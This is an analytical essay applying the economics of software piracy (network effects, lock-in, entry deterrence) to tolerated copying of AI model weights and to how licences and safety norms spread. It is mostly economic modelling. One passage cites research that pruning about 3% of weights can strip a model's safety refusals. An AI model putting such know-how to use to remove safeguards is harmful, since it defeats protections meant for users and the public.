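# Whether tolerated copying of AI model weights entrenches developers and safety norms

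## What it means to tolerate copying of model weights

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has billions or trillions of them, stored in files. Anyone who has the files and suitable hardware can run the model, change it and pass it on without the developer's help. Some developers guard their weights closely, while others publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model an *open-weight model*. Between these two cases, developers forbid a good deal of copying but do little to stop it, as when leaked files stay online or nobody enforces the licence terms.

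Economists who studied software piracy argued that a seller can gain from unpaid copies, because a program may be worth more to each user when many people use it. If weights work the same way, a developer that tolerates copying of its weights may become hard for rivals to displace, and its safety practices may spread too. Whether that happens depends partly on what people copy and partly on whether the developer could have stopped them.

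### Weights, base models and derivatives

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) explains in lay terms that a line in a weights file might be an instruction to set the values of matrix 5 in layer 3 to 0.1, 1.2 and so on. Training starts from random values and adjusts them until the outputs improve, so no person picks the individual numbers. A separate program, the inference software, does the arithmetic, and a programmer who has the weights can usually rewrite that program easily. The weights are the expensive part. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026).

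A *base model* is one that others build on, usually by *fine-tuning* it. Fine-tuning means training the model further on additional data, such as legal documents or text in a language it handled badly. The result is a *derivative*, whose weights are an altered version of the base model's. People also make derivatives by merging the weights of several models or by compressing a model.

The most common form of compression is *quantisation*, which stores each weight with fewer binary digits. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights in a download of 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models. That is about 4.5 bits per weight. At 16 bits, a common precision for training, it would take up 5.6 terabytes. Lower precision can reduce accuracy somewhat, but it lets a model run on cheaper machines.

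*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) uses "derivative" much more broadly, to include a model's outputs and any model that learns from those outputs. The narrower sense works better for asking who depends on whose model, because imitating a model is different from copying its weights.

Such imitation is called *distillation*. A student model trains on a teacher model's answers to a great many questions. The student ends up with its own weights, and the teacher's files never leave the developer's servers. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reported that in July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's model Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, called accusations of this kind unsubstantiated. Even if this one is true, Moonshot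 copied Fable 5's behaviour, not its weights.

A fine-tuned copy of Llama, Meta's open-weight model family, still belongs to that family, and tools made for the original will mostly work with it. A model trained only on another model's answers may be incompatible with that model's tools and may compete with it. Stanford researchers built Alpaca in 2023 by fine-tuning Llama's weights on answers from OpenAI's system, so Alpaca enlarged Meta's family while imitating OpenAI's product.

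### Four ways for weights to spread

"Piracy" fits best when an intruder or insider takes weights that the developer meant to keep secret. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights. A developer can tolerate such a theft only after it happens, if it could pursue the copies but leaves them alone.

Weights can also leak when a developer shares them under a research-only licence and a recipient passes them on. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and copies soon circulated far beyond them. A recipient who passes on the file breaks a promise to the developer, but people who later download it may never have dealt with the developer at all. As Henderson and Lemley point out, terms of use bind at most the parties who dealt with the company. Those later downloaders are therefore pirates only if some other law,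 such as copyright, protects the weights.

A restrictive open-weight licence lets anyone download the model but restricts certain uses. The Kimi K3 licence, for example, requires some larger companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, as Willison (2026) noted in a second post. The nearest software parallel is a business that runs on a program licensed free for home use. Breaches of this sort seem to be common. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the application's makers removed restrictive clauses by relicensing the work on permissive terms. This figure doesn't measure how often the model's developer knew.

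The last group is permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which allow almost anything. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found them on 61.4% of the 500 top models it examined. Another 17.8% had custom licences with rules on acceptable use, and 3.4% were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate use policy. Even permissive licences require publishers to include the licence text and a copyright notice, but publishers neglect this. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 462 items that large organisations had labelled permissive on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and only seven included both.

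Copying a permissively licensed model breaks no rule, provided the copier meets the license's paperwork requirements. It is much more like using a free product than like piracy. Unlike pirated software, free weights have no paying customers, so the developer must earn its money from a *complement*, something it sells alongside the free product, such as hosting, chips or support. By number of models, most of what spreads today is permissively licensed, so a theory built on piracy will need some adjustment before it applies.

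### When a developer is tolerating something

The legal scholar Tim Wu named the idea "tolerated use." Wu's *Tolerated Use* (2008) applies the term to uses of copyrighted works that technically infringe but that the owners put up with. A Slate essay, also titled *Tolerated Use*, described film and television companies waiting to see whether copying hurt them before they involved lawyers. In 2006 the broadcaster NBC told YouTube to take down infringing clips, then changed its mind and began supplying clips itself.

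NBC had a right that it could choose whether to enforce, but a developer of AI models may have no such right over its weights. Henderson and Lemley think that copyright probably does not cover weights in the United States, for two reasons. Copyright requires a human author, but an automated process sets the individual numbers. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably nothing else. Courts do protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, although hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley distinguish it from weights because it translates something a programmer wrote, and weights do not. No court had settled the matter when they wrote, and RedMonk still described it as unsettled in September 2026.

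If copyright does not protect model weights, a restrictive licence loses most of its force, because such licences rely on copyright. The developer can still use weaker tools, such as sending takedown notices or asking hosting sites to delete copies. Bengio and colleagues judge that deletion stops many casual users, though determined ones will find the file elsewhere. Meta sent takedown notices against copies of LLaMA but stopped as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices, so its tolerance of copying was at least as much a retreat as a choice.

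A lack of lawsuits is poor evidence of tolerance, because a developer might not sue either because it welcomes the copying or because its lawyers expect to lose. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over breaches of its responsible-use terms. At least one developer has reportedly acted without going to court. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, an undated repost and a weak source, reports that Meta sent a legal notice to a project that then withdrew its Llama derivatives.

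*Tolerated diffusion* is the spread of weights that a developer could hinder, by law or by technology, but chooses not to. A permissive release qualifies only in the broad sense that the developer could have kept the weights private or attached conditions. Once a developer has published a model under Apache 2.0, it can change the terms only for later models. Under a *loose licence*, which is restrictive on paper but weakly enforced, the developer can still decide to enforce the existing terms, though its claims may not hold up in court.

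### Why users stay

A product has a *network effect* if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, separates direct effects, as when more people join a telephone network, from indirect effects, which work through a related market. For example, a popular operating system attracts more application software, which makes the system more attractive. Users who don't pay add to these effects as much as those who do, and together they make up the *installed base*.

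A *switching cost* is what a user must spend or give up to move to a rival. Learning a new software package is one example. A programmer who has written thousands of lines of code for one operating system faces a larger switching cost. In a 1997 memo drafted for Bill Gates and quoted by eWeek, Microsoft manager Aaron Contorer wrote that the cost of leaving Windows "has given customers the patience to stick with Windows through all our mistakes".

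*Lock-in* occurs when users stay with a product they would not choose afresh because leaving is too difficult or expensive. A small firm with ten years of accounts in one program's file format may be locked in. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) distinguishes switching costs, which give a vendor power over its existing buyers, from network effects, which give it power over other buyers. This distinction matters for free copies.

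*Entrenchment* is a product's market lead that outlasts the quality or price advantage that produced it. Contorer claimed this for Windows, writing that Microsoft would have been dead long before without the Windows programming interface. This is an insider's opinion rather than a measurement, but it illustrates the term. Users can be locked in to a product that never led its market, so evidence of lock-in alone doesn't establish entrenchment.

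### Three tests for an entrenched lead

A model family (the successive models one developer releases under one name) may lead because its models are good. Three questions help distinguish this from entrenchment.

One test of entrenchment is whether a developer's lead survives a better or cheaper rival. A lead that nobody has challenged is uninformative. The test needs a rival with a known arrival date, some measure of quality or price, and usage figures from before and after. It should count usage by model family, since someone who moves from Llama 2 to Llama 3 hasn't left the family. A slow decline is harder to interpret, because large shares tend to shrink even where switching costs are real. Klemperer attributes this to a "fat-cat" effect, in which a firm with many captive customers keeps its price high and leaves room for entrants to win the new ones. A leader that gives its weights away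 has no price to raise, though it could perhaps do something similar by tightening its licence.

*Would users choose the product afresh?* Newcomers' choices help answer this because they have invested nothing yet. If they pick the rival while established users stay put, switching costs are probably holding the established users. If newcomers join the leader although they think the rival's model is better, a network effect is the likelier explanation. But it can be hard to establish which product is better. Economists have argued for decades over whether the QWERTY keyboard beat a superior layout, and critics dispute even the facts of the case. Klemperer replies that, whichever layout was best, early typists had no good way to wait for an improved design, so the market never fairly tested the question. Spulber, in *Unlocking Technology*, is more sceptical that network effects trap markets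 in a technology at all.

*Did tolerance cause the lead?* Developers that release weights freely may also release good models and release them often, and either could explain their popularity. RedMonk notes that several developers have changed their terms between versions, but the models changed too, so comparing versions doesn't isolate the effect of the terms. Alibaba put a 27-billion-parameter version of its Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache 2.0 and a 2.4-trillion-parameter version under a commercially restrictive licence. If people build more on the smaller one, the reason may be its licence or its much lower hardware requirements. A sudden change in enforcement while the model stayed the same would be much better evidence.

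### Developers, standards and practices

Entrenching a developer is different from entrenching a technical standard. A developer is entrenched if users stay with its successive models after better ones appear. A standard, such as a file format or a programming interface, can last much longer than its originator's lead because rivals can adopt it. As Klemperer explains, such compatibility often cancels the advantage of a large installed base. A standard's success can therefore weaken its originator's hold on users. For example, the QWERTY layout is firmly entrenched but doesn't protect any keyboard maker from competitors.

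A *safety default* is the behaviour or setting that a user gets without changing anything, such as a model's refusal to explain how to build a bomb. A copy of the weights includes the refusals that training put there, at least until someone alters it. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which pruning just 3% of the weights could remove them. A *safety norm* is a practice that developers follow because they expect it of one another, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Copying the weights does not pass on that practice. The licence may not require it either, because licences that meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, including MIT and Apache 2.0, cannot restrict the purposes for which people use the model.

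A developer might still influence practice by other means. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) treats openness as a relation between firms that can give the firm supplying the model some control over those that build on it. The developer could have this control without selling anything, but only if the downstream firms keep following its guidance after they have the weights and are free to ignore it. A developer could therefore keep its users while they discard its safety measures, or lose them all to a rival that has adopted its safety tests.

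## Why a seller can gain from copies nobody pays for

Free copies compete with the original product, so copying normally reduces the seller's earnings. Belleflamme and Peitz (2010), in *Digital Piracy*, describe the standard model of this loss. A single firm sells a program of quality q at price p. Users differ in how much they care about quality, and a user of type θ gets θq − p from buying. A copy has only a fraction α of the original's quality, and obtaining it involves effort or the risk of a fine, which is equivalent to paying a price c, so copying gives αθq − c. The seller therefore faces the same competition as if a rival firm sold a product of quality αq at price c.

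Suppose that q is 1 and that types range evenly from 0 to 1. Without copying, the seller's best price is 0.50. Half the users buy, for a profit of 0.25 per potential user. Now suppose there are free copies half as good as the original. People can get half the value for free, so they will pay only for the other half. The best price falls to 0.25 and the profit to 0.125. More generally, if free copies are α times as good as the original, profit is (1 − α)/4, which falls to zero as α approaches 1.

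A copying cost gives the seller some protection. In this example, a cost of 0.25 or more would leave price and profit unchanged, because anyone who valued a copy that highly would rather buy the original. At lower costs, the seller can cut its price until copying stops, or charge more and let some people copy, but either way it earns less than it would without copying. In the longer term, lower profits can also weaken the seller's incentive to improve the product (Novos and Waldman 1984).

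### How extra users can raise the price

In the standard model, a copier contributes nothing to anyone else. Conner and Rumelt (1991), in *Software Piracy*, added a network effect and found that a seller could sometimes earn more by leaving its program unprotected, even with a lot of piracy. They attributed the network effect to people choosing a program that many others use because this reduces the work of learning it and adapting it to their needs. Protection turns some pirates into buyers but drives others away, which makes the program worth less to the remaining users. If the network effect is strong enough, the seller loses more from this drop in value than it gains from the new buyers.

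Peitz and Waelbroeck (2003), in *Piracy of Digital Products*, note that Conner and Rumelt assumed their demand curve instead of deriving it from users' choices. Takeyama (1994) did derive one, and Belleflamme and Peitz give a simplified version that is easy to work through by hand.

There are two groups of users, each of size 1. A high-value user gets a benefit of N from the original, where N is the number of people using the program, whether or not they paid. A low-value user gets εN, where ε is a fraction between 0 and 1. A copy is free and gives each user a fraction α of the benefit of the original. The seller must charge everyone the same price.

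Let ε be 0.3 and α be 0.2. If nobody can copy, the seller does better by charging 0.6 than by charging 1. The program is worth 0.6 to a low-value user when everyone has it, so at that price everyone buys and the profit is 1.2. At a price of 1, only the high-value group would buy, for a profit of 1.

If people can copy the program, the low-value users will use it whatever the price, so N is 2 even when only the high-value group pays. A high-value user gets 2 from the original and 0.4 from a copy, so the seller can charge the difference, 1.6. The seller no longer needs a low price to build its user base, and its profit rises by a third, to 1.6.

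| Situation (ε = 0.3) | Price | Buyers | Users | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copying, high-value group buys | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| No copying, everyone buys | 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Copying, α = 0.2 | 1.6 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Copying, α = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |

The gain disappears if the copy is too good. At α = 0.5, a high-value user will pay only 1.0 for the original, so the seller would be better off stopping the copying. At α = 0.4, the seller earns the same whether it tolerates copying or stops it.

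If ε is below 1/4, the seller would not have sold to low-value users anyway, and tolerance pays whenever α is below 0.5. If ε is between 1/4 and 1/2, tolerance pays if 2(1 − α) is greater than 4ε. If ε is above 1/2, tolerance never pays, because low-value users are worth too much as customers. In all three cases, the seller loses money by tolerating a copy worth more than half the original.

Copying can benefit the seller but hurt its paying customers. In the example with α = 0.2, the higher price cuts a high-value user's net benefit from 1.4 to 0.4, while a low-value user gains only 0.12. The total benefit to the seller and users falls from 2.6 to 2.12. If ε is 0.1 instead, everyone gains from copying, because without it the seller would have sold only to the high-value group and charged them the full value of a program with few users.

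Belleflamme (2003) reached a less favourable result with a similar model, finding that copying still reduces profit unless the network effect is fairly strong. Types are evenly distributed, as in the standard model, and the network adds the same amount, μN, for every type. A user of type θ gets (θ + μN)q − p from the original and α(θ + μN)q − c from a copy.

The case of free copies with q = 1 shows how narrow the exception is. Profit with copying is (1 − α)(1 + μ)²/4 for μ up to 1. Without copying, it is 1/(4(1 − μ)) for μ up to 1/2, and μ above that. Copying does best relative to no copying at μ = 1/3, and even there it raises profit only if α is below about 0.16. A copy with α = 0.2, which raised profit by a third in the two-group example, lowers it here at every value of μ. The two-group model separates payers cleanly from copiers, but with a continuous range of users, there are always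 some near the dividing line who would have bought the program and now copy it.

### Two competing sellers

Shy and Thisse (1999), in *A Strategic Approach to Software Protection*, modeled competition between two firms at opposite ends of a line of length 1. Users are spread along the line according to taste, and each loses benefit in proportion to their distance from the product they use. Each also gains μ times the number of people using the same product. Half of the users value support, such as help and documentation, at a large amount, s, while the other half have no use for it.

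Copies are free and perfect in this model, but support comes only with a purchase. Users who want support therefore buy if the price is below s. The others copy if they can, or go without if neither product suits them.

When network effects are weak, each firm earns (1 − μ)/2 if both protect their programs and (1 − 2μ)/(2(1 − μ)) if neither does. At μ = 0.2, that is 0.40 with protection and 0.375 without. The two firms split the same paying customers in both cases, but copying makes them compete harder, which lowers the price from 0.80 to 0.75. They compete harder because a firm that wins a buyer from its rival also draws copiers, which makes its product more attractive to the next buyer.

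Once μ exceeds about 0.44, protection gives each firm a strong reason to cut its price and sell to people who don't want support, because they would enlarge its network. Each firm's profit with protection becomes (1 − 2μ)(3 − 4μ)/(2(1 − μ)(5 − 8μ)²). At μ = 0.45, the price is only 0.07 and each firm earns about 0.056. If neither firm protects, the people who don't want support copy instead, the price is 0.18, and each firm earns about 0.091.

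Tolerance only limits how much a price war reduces the firms' profits. Their profit of 0.091 is still less than a quarter of what they would earn under either policy if network effects were weak (μ = 0.2).

Each firm might also choose its policy without knowing what the other will do. These are the profits for each combination of policies, recomputed from the model's demand equations.

| μ | Both protect | Neither protects | One protects: its profit | One protects: rival's profit |
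|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.379 | 0.396 |
| 0.30 | 0.350 | 0.286 | 0.297 | 0.340 |
| 0.45 | 0.056 | 0.091 | 0.068 | 0.073 |

Regardless of what its rival does, a firm earns more by protecting at 0.20 and 0.30 and by allowing copies at 0.45. Shy and Thisse also reported that only one firm would protect at moderate values of μ and that both might protect at high values, but the recomputed profits support neither claim. Peitz (2004), in a comment also titled *A Strategic Approach to Software Protection*, corrected a separate mistake about the outcomes under protection. Belleflamme and Peitz's later account retains the main result that copying raises both firms' profits when network effects are strong and lowers profits when those effects are weak.

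That result depends on the assumption that firms allowing copies never compete for the low-value users. Jain (2008) dropped this assumption and found something close to the opposite. Without network effects, copying can help both firms, because the most price-sensitive users stop buying and the firms have less reason to undercut each other. With strong network effects, copying can intensify price competition, and strict enforcement by one firm can ease it. To predict the effect of tolerance, one has to know whether the firms would otherwise have competed for the copiers.

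### When the seller has a better option

Tolerated copying is a crude form of price discrimination, in which one group pays the full price and the other pays nothing. King and Lampe (2003) pointed out that a seller may do better by selling a cheaper, inferior version itself. In the two-group example with ε = 0.3 and α = 0.2, suppose the seller can stop all copying and makes its own version that is as limited as the copy was. Low-value users would pay 0.12 for it, and high-value users would then pay up to 1.72 for the original. Total profit is 1.84, compared with 1.6 from tolerating copies, with the same number of users. Tolerating copies is more profitable only if the cheap version costs more than 0.24 to make.

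Copying can itself lead a seller to offer more than one version. Alvisi, Argentesi and Carbonara (2002), in *Piracy and Quality Choice in Monopolistic Markets*, studied a monopolist that would offer only one version if nobody could copy it. Once people could copy it, the monopolist might add a cheaper version to win back those who did.

*A Network Effects Perspective on Software Piracy* describes a strategy in which the seller tolerates copying until users are locked in, then charges high prices to those who want to become legal customers and avoid a lawsuit. This requires a credible threat to sue, which AI developers may not have because it is unclear whether copyright protects weights. The paper also describes tolerated copying as a way to keep new rivals out, which could make it worthwhile even when it lowers profit in the short run.

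A deeper objection is that a seller can have more reason to prevent copying when extra users add more value to the paid version. Poddar and Lu (2017), in *Impact of Network Externality on End-User Piracy*, modelled a monopolist that can spend money on making copying harder, and found that it should spend more as this network effect gets stronger. Tolerating some copying was profitable only when legal protection was weak and users' tastes varied widely relative to the strength of the network effect.

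This is because their model assumes that an extra copier adds exactly as much to the value of a copy as to the value of the original. The gap between the two values limits what the seller can charge anyone who could copy instead, and here it stays the same. In Takeyama's model the gap is (1 − α)N, so each copier widens it. Both assumptions are reasonable for some products. A larger user base will raise the price only if paying customers benefit from it more than copiers do.

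In *Software Piracy in the Presence of Open Source Alternatives* (2017), Machado, Sainam and colleagues also found that stronger network effects usually call for more protection. The seller in their model sets its price and its level of protection together, so it can often turn copiers into buyers instead of driving them out of the market. They argue that Conner and Rumelt got the opposite result partly by taking the price as given.

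They also found that good copies reduce profit more when network effects are stronger. In one set of their results, improving the copy from 60% to 99% of the original's quality cuts profit by 46% when the strength of the network effect is 0.2 on their scale, and by 60% when it is 0.4.

Machado and colleagues then added a free or very cheap open-source rival and simulated the market, using samples of 1,000 users and 360 combinations of assumptions. The seller's best response was to lower its price and relax its protection. Pirates now helped the seller by enlarging its network at the rival's expense. High-quality copies, which hurt the seller when it had the market to itself, now limited its losses.

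### From software to weights

The most important parameter for model weights is α. A copied weights file is identical to the developer's, and so is a copy of that copy, so α is close to 1 for the file alone. In the two-group example with α = 0.95, the seller would earn 0.1 with copying and 1.2 without it.

Shy and Thisse's firms could gain from perfect copies only because their customers were paying for support. An AI developer would also have to sell a service alongside the weights, such as hosting or support. α then measures the value of the bare weights relative to the weights and service together. In the two-group model, the developer gains from copying only if the service provides more than half of the value a paying customer gets. That figure depends on the model's very simple assumptions, but it suggests that a help desk would not be enough.

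The developer must also be able to keep other firms from selling the same complement. Shy and Thisse assume that copiers cannot get support from an independent supplier. That assumption fits permissively licensed weights poorly, since any company with enough hardware may host the model and sell access to it. Competition among hosts will tend to push the price towards the cost of running the model. The developer can then earn much only if its own service is better or cheaper to run.

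A licence can reserve some of this business for the developer, as Kimi K3's does with its terms for larger hosting companies. Liebowitz (1985) described something similar for academic journals, whose publishers could charge libraries more than individuals because libraries were easy to identify and their readers made many photocopies. A large hosting company is also easy to identify, and it serves a model to many users from one set of weights. The developer doesn't need to find every copier if it can charge the few companies through which most of them get access.

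The value of α will differ from one user to another. Peitz and Waelbroeck stress that, in Takeyama's model, the seller can separate high-value users from low-value users only if the high-value users lose more by settling for a copy. With weights, they may lose less. A bank that sends a model millions of requests a day can afford its own servers and may prefer to keep its data in-house, so the bare weights could suit it almost as well as the developer's service. A student without a powerful computer may need hosting more but has less money to spend on it.

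The copying cost c was mostly effort and legal risk for software, but it is mostly hardware for weights. A home computer cannot hold a model as large as Kimi K3 in memory. A moderate copying cost helps the developer because it makes the paid service more attractive. In the two-group example with α = 0.2, a copying cost of 0.12 raises profit from 1.6 to 1.72. If the cost is any higher, low-value users stop copying, the network shrinks and profit falls back to 1.2. A very large model may therefore attract few unpaid users, even if the developer enforces its licence very loosely, unless other companies host it cheaply.

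Two other parameters look more favourable to tolerance. Students and hobbyists would probably pay little for access, so ε may be small, and the developer would give up little revenue by letting them copy. Shy and Thisse measure μ relative to how much users' tastes differ between the two products. Many people could switch between two similar language models without minding much, so even a modest network effect might count as strong. But strong network effects also mean low profits in the Shy and Thisse model. Once μ reaches 1/2, no stable pair of prices lets both firms make money.

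It is less clear whether unpaid users of weights widen the gap between the free version and the paid one. The software tools they write for a model and the advice they publish on fine-tuning it usually help people who run their own copies as well as the developer's customers. The gap widens if the developer can use this work to improve its service in ways that others can't easily match. If it can't, Poddar and Lu's assumption fits better, and a larger network gives the developer no reason to tolerate copying.

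The theory also assumes that the seller could have stopped the copying, which an AI developer may be unable to do after a leak or a public release. It is therefore more useful for deciding whether to release weights, or how carefully to guard them, than for deciding whether to pursue copies already in circulation.

Finally, most of these models leave out free rivals, which AI developers face. A developer that guards its weights can't count on turning would-be copiers into customers, because they can download another company's model for free. By Machado and colleagues' reasoning, this strengthens the case for tolerance. Yet in their simulations, the open-source product mainly attracted people who would otherwise have pirated the seller's program, and piracy fell even though the seller had relaxed its controls. A developer that tolerates copying to gain unpaid users may likewise find that many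 potential users have already chosen another developer's free model.

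## How free copies can keep competitors out

Takeyama's seller profits from copying because unpaid users make the program more valuable to paying ones, even if no competitor leaves the market or stays out of it. Copying can also help a seller by leaving a would-be competitor with too little revenue to justify entering. The seller might then tolerate copying that reduces its own sales, because it would lose more by sharing the market. Copying can keep competitors out in this way without a network effect.

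### How copying shrinks a newcomer's market

Suppose one company already sells a program and another is deciding whether to develop a similar one. The newcomer must pay a fixed development cost before it earns anything. If the incumbent lets people copy its program, users with little to spend take the copy. Users with more to spend now have a cheap alternative, so they will pay less for either company's product. If this lowers the newcomer's expected revenue below its development cost, it stays out. The incumbent also loses revenue to copying, but it has already paid for development and keeps all the remaining customers.

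*Copyright protection and entry deterrence* (Inceoglu, 2015) models how copying can keep out a newcomer whose product differs somewhat from the incumbent's. The incumbent prefers less than full copyright protection if entry costs enough, if users value the product highly enough, or if users are similar enough to one another. *Digital Product Piracy and Competition* (Okçuoğlu, 2011), a master's thesis that Inceoglu supervised, analyses a simpler case with identical products and no network effect.

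This example applies Okçuoğlu's formulas to a hypothetical market. Users' valuations of the program are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A copy gives each user 75% of the original's value, minus 0.1 for the effort and risk of copying. Developing a competing program costs 0.06 per potential user.

| Situation | Price | Buyers | Copiers | Incumbent's profit | Newcomer's profit after entry cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
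| No copying, newcomer stays out | 0.50 | 50% | 0% | 0.250 | 0 |
| No copying, newcomer enters | 0.33 | 67% | 0% | 0.111 | 0.051 |
| Copying possible, newcomer enters | 0.13 | 87% | 0% | 0.058 | −0.002 |
| Copying possible, newcomer stays out | 0.18 | 70% | 17% | 0.123 | 0 |

The incumbent would prefer to have the market to itself with no copying, but the newcomer would then enter. The incumbent earns 0.111 with a competitor and 0.123 with copying, so tolerating copies earns it about 10% more. If the newcomer entered while copying was possible, the price would fall so low that nobody would bother to copy. The option to copy keeps the newcomer out by limiting what it could charge, even if few people would actually copy.

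Allowing copying to deter a newcomer raises the incumbent's profit in this example only if the entry cost is between about 0.05 and 0.11. Above that range, the newcomer stays out whatever the incumbent does, so the incumbent may as well protect its product fully. Below it, the incumbent would have to allow so much copying that sharing the market would be more profitable. Below 0.028, even free copying would not keep the newcomer out. If a copy were worth 90% of the original, the range would start at about 0.056.

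Preventing copying may also cost the incumbent money, which makes tolerating copies attractive at lower entry costs. For one such prevention cost, Okçuoğlu concluded that deterring a competitor would be profitable at entry costs of 0.027 or more. That calculation understates what the incumbent could earn by sharing the market, and correcting it raises the threshold to about 0.043.

In *Piracy as an entry deterrence strategy in software market*, Nie, Zhong and colleagues (2022) also found that deterrence matters when entry costs are moderate. At those costs, the incumbent tolerates piracy if the newcomer is a more serious threat than piracy. The result held when they added a network effect, a cost of deterring entry, or a newcomer with a higher-end product. For AI models, the relevant figure is the cost of entry relative to the revenue a newcomer could expect. The cost of training a leading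 model may be a high barrier in a small market but a minor one in a market worth many billions.

This strategy can fail if the incumbent can change its mind. Once the newcomer has entered, the incumbent in the example earns 0.058 if it keeps allowing copying and 0.111 if it stops it. A newcomer that expects a crackdown will therefore enter anyway. Allowing copying is easier to commit to with model weights than with most software, because a developer can't take back files that people have already downloaded. Publishing weights under a permissive licence is a more believable commitment than not enforcing a restrictive one, but it covers only the models already published, and the newcomer will also consider future ones.

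Keeping a competitor out doesn't always hurt users in the short run. In the example, users pay about half as much when copying keeps the newcomer out as they would with two protected sellers. But Inceoglu found that users could be worse off when they value the product highly, because copying then brings in no new users.

### Windows against Linux

Past users can also protect an incumbent. *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006) models competition between Windows and the free operating system Linux. In the model, past users make each system more valuable to new users by reporting faults and attracting compatible software, although this effect fades.

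In each period of the model, a new group of users of total size 1 chooses between Windows at price p and Linux for free. The competitive position is y = y_W − s·y_L, where y_W and y_L are the total adoption of Windows and Linux so far. In the model, s is greater than 1 because Linux improves more with each user. As y rises, Windows becomes more valuable and Linux becomes less valuable.

Let y be Microsoft's lead, and b(y) the difference in value between the two systems for the keenest user. To win a share q of the new users, Microsoft must set its price at b(y)(1 − q). The lead then changes by q − s(1 − q) − δy, where δ is the rate at which past adoption loses its effect.

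If Microsoft cared only about current profit, it would charge half of b(y), the difference in value between Windows and Linux, and win half of the new users each time. Linux would eventually overtake Windows, because each Linux user counts for more. If Microsoft plans ahead, it charges less to protect its lead, y, which can be expensive. When each Linux user counts four times as much as a Windows user (s = 4), Windows needs more than 80% of new users to keep y above zero, so its price must be less than a fifth of b(y).

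Even if Windows is free, its lead over Linux, y, can't rise above 1/δ, where δ is the share of the effect of past adoption that fades each period. If a tenth fades, the largest possible lead is equivalent to ten groups of new users; if half fades, it is equivalent to two. Microsoft can stay in the market if Windows would be worth more than Linux at that maximum lead. This condition is the same however much faster Linux learns (s), because Microsoft can always cut its price until very few people choose Linux.

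Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat then assume that a small share of each new group copies Windows. Some of these people would otherwise have bought it, and others would have used Linux. Each person who copies Windows instead of using Linux adds 1 to y_W and subtracts 1 from y_L, which improves Microsoft's position by 1 + s, or 5 if s is 4. More piracy therefore widens the long-run gap in users between Windows and Linux, and data from 45 countries weakly supported this result. Whether piracy also raises Microsoft's profit depends on how many copiers would otherwise have paid. Machado and colleagues object that the model takes the piracy rate as given, although Microsoft could influence it through its price and copy protection.

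The incumbent can also lose by the same arithmetic. If a fifth of new users are committed to Linux, perhaps because of government purchasing rules, Microsoft can't keep y above zero at s = 4 even by giving Windows away. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat show more generally that enough committed Linux users will push Windows out of the market.

### What copiers would otherwise have used

Copying helps to exclude a free rival only if the copier would otherwise have considered that rival. *How Can Proprietary Software Firms Take Advantage Over Open Source Communities?* (Le Texier and Zeroukhi, 2015) studies a firm that faces both pirated copies of its program and a free open-source alternative. Some users choose between buying the program and using the open-source one, and never copy. The rest choose between buying and copying, and never consider open source. The firm decides whether to make its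 program compatible with the open-source one, how strongly to protect its program against copying, and what to charge.

Le Texier and Zeroukhi found that the firm always earns more when there is piracy. If half the users are potential copiers and the strength of the network effect is 0.5 on the paper's scale, the firm earns 0.125 without piracy and 0.154 with it, provided that it keeps its program incompatible with the open-source one. Copiers enlarge the firm's network, and open-source users don't benefit from that. Some of the gain comes from protection, which makes copies less convenient. With piracy but no protection, the firm would earn 0.146.

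If the two programs are compatible, both sets of users belong to the same network. A firm that couldn't hinder copying would then earn 0.125, the same as it earns without piracy. An AI developer can't make downloaded weights less useful, so it is close to this position if the same software runs its models and its rivals'.

The comparison also favours piracy by assumption. Without piracy, every user considers the open-source program, but once piracy is possible, half of them never do. This assumption may suit people who install a pirated copy of a program they already know. It seems less plausible for people who download models from a site like Hugging Face, where competing models are just as easy to find.

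Copies of two commercial products can also compete with each other. *Which Enemy to Dance with?* (2023) modelled this for two software firms and found that eliminating piracy would not necessarily raise their profits, because pirated products have a "buffer effect". The paper describes this as an advantage of desktop software over software that runs only on the seller's servers, which users cannot copy.

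The paper also distinguishes between two effects of fighting piracy. A firm's efforts may make its own product harder to copy, but they may also protect its competitor's, for instance by closing a site that offers both. A firm always gains when its efforts become more effective against copying of the competitor's product. It can lose when they become more effective only against copying of its own, perhaps because people switch to copying the competitor's. An AI developer that goes after copies of its own leaked model could likewise send users to other developers' weights. Both firms in the paper's economic model are already in the market, so it is better evidence about competition between established developers than about keeping new ones out.

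### Tolerating copies early and tightening later

A developer might tolerate copying while it builds a user base, then restrict it. Blackburn (2002), in *Complementarities and Network Externalities in Casually Copied Goods*, explained why this could be profitable. When a monopolist decides how easy its product is to copy, it weighs the lower price buyers will pay if copying is easier against the larger network of users that copying creates.

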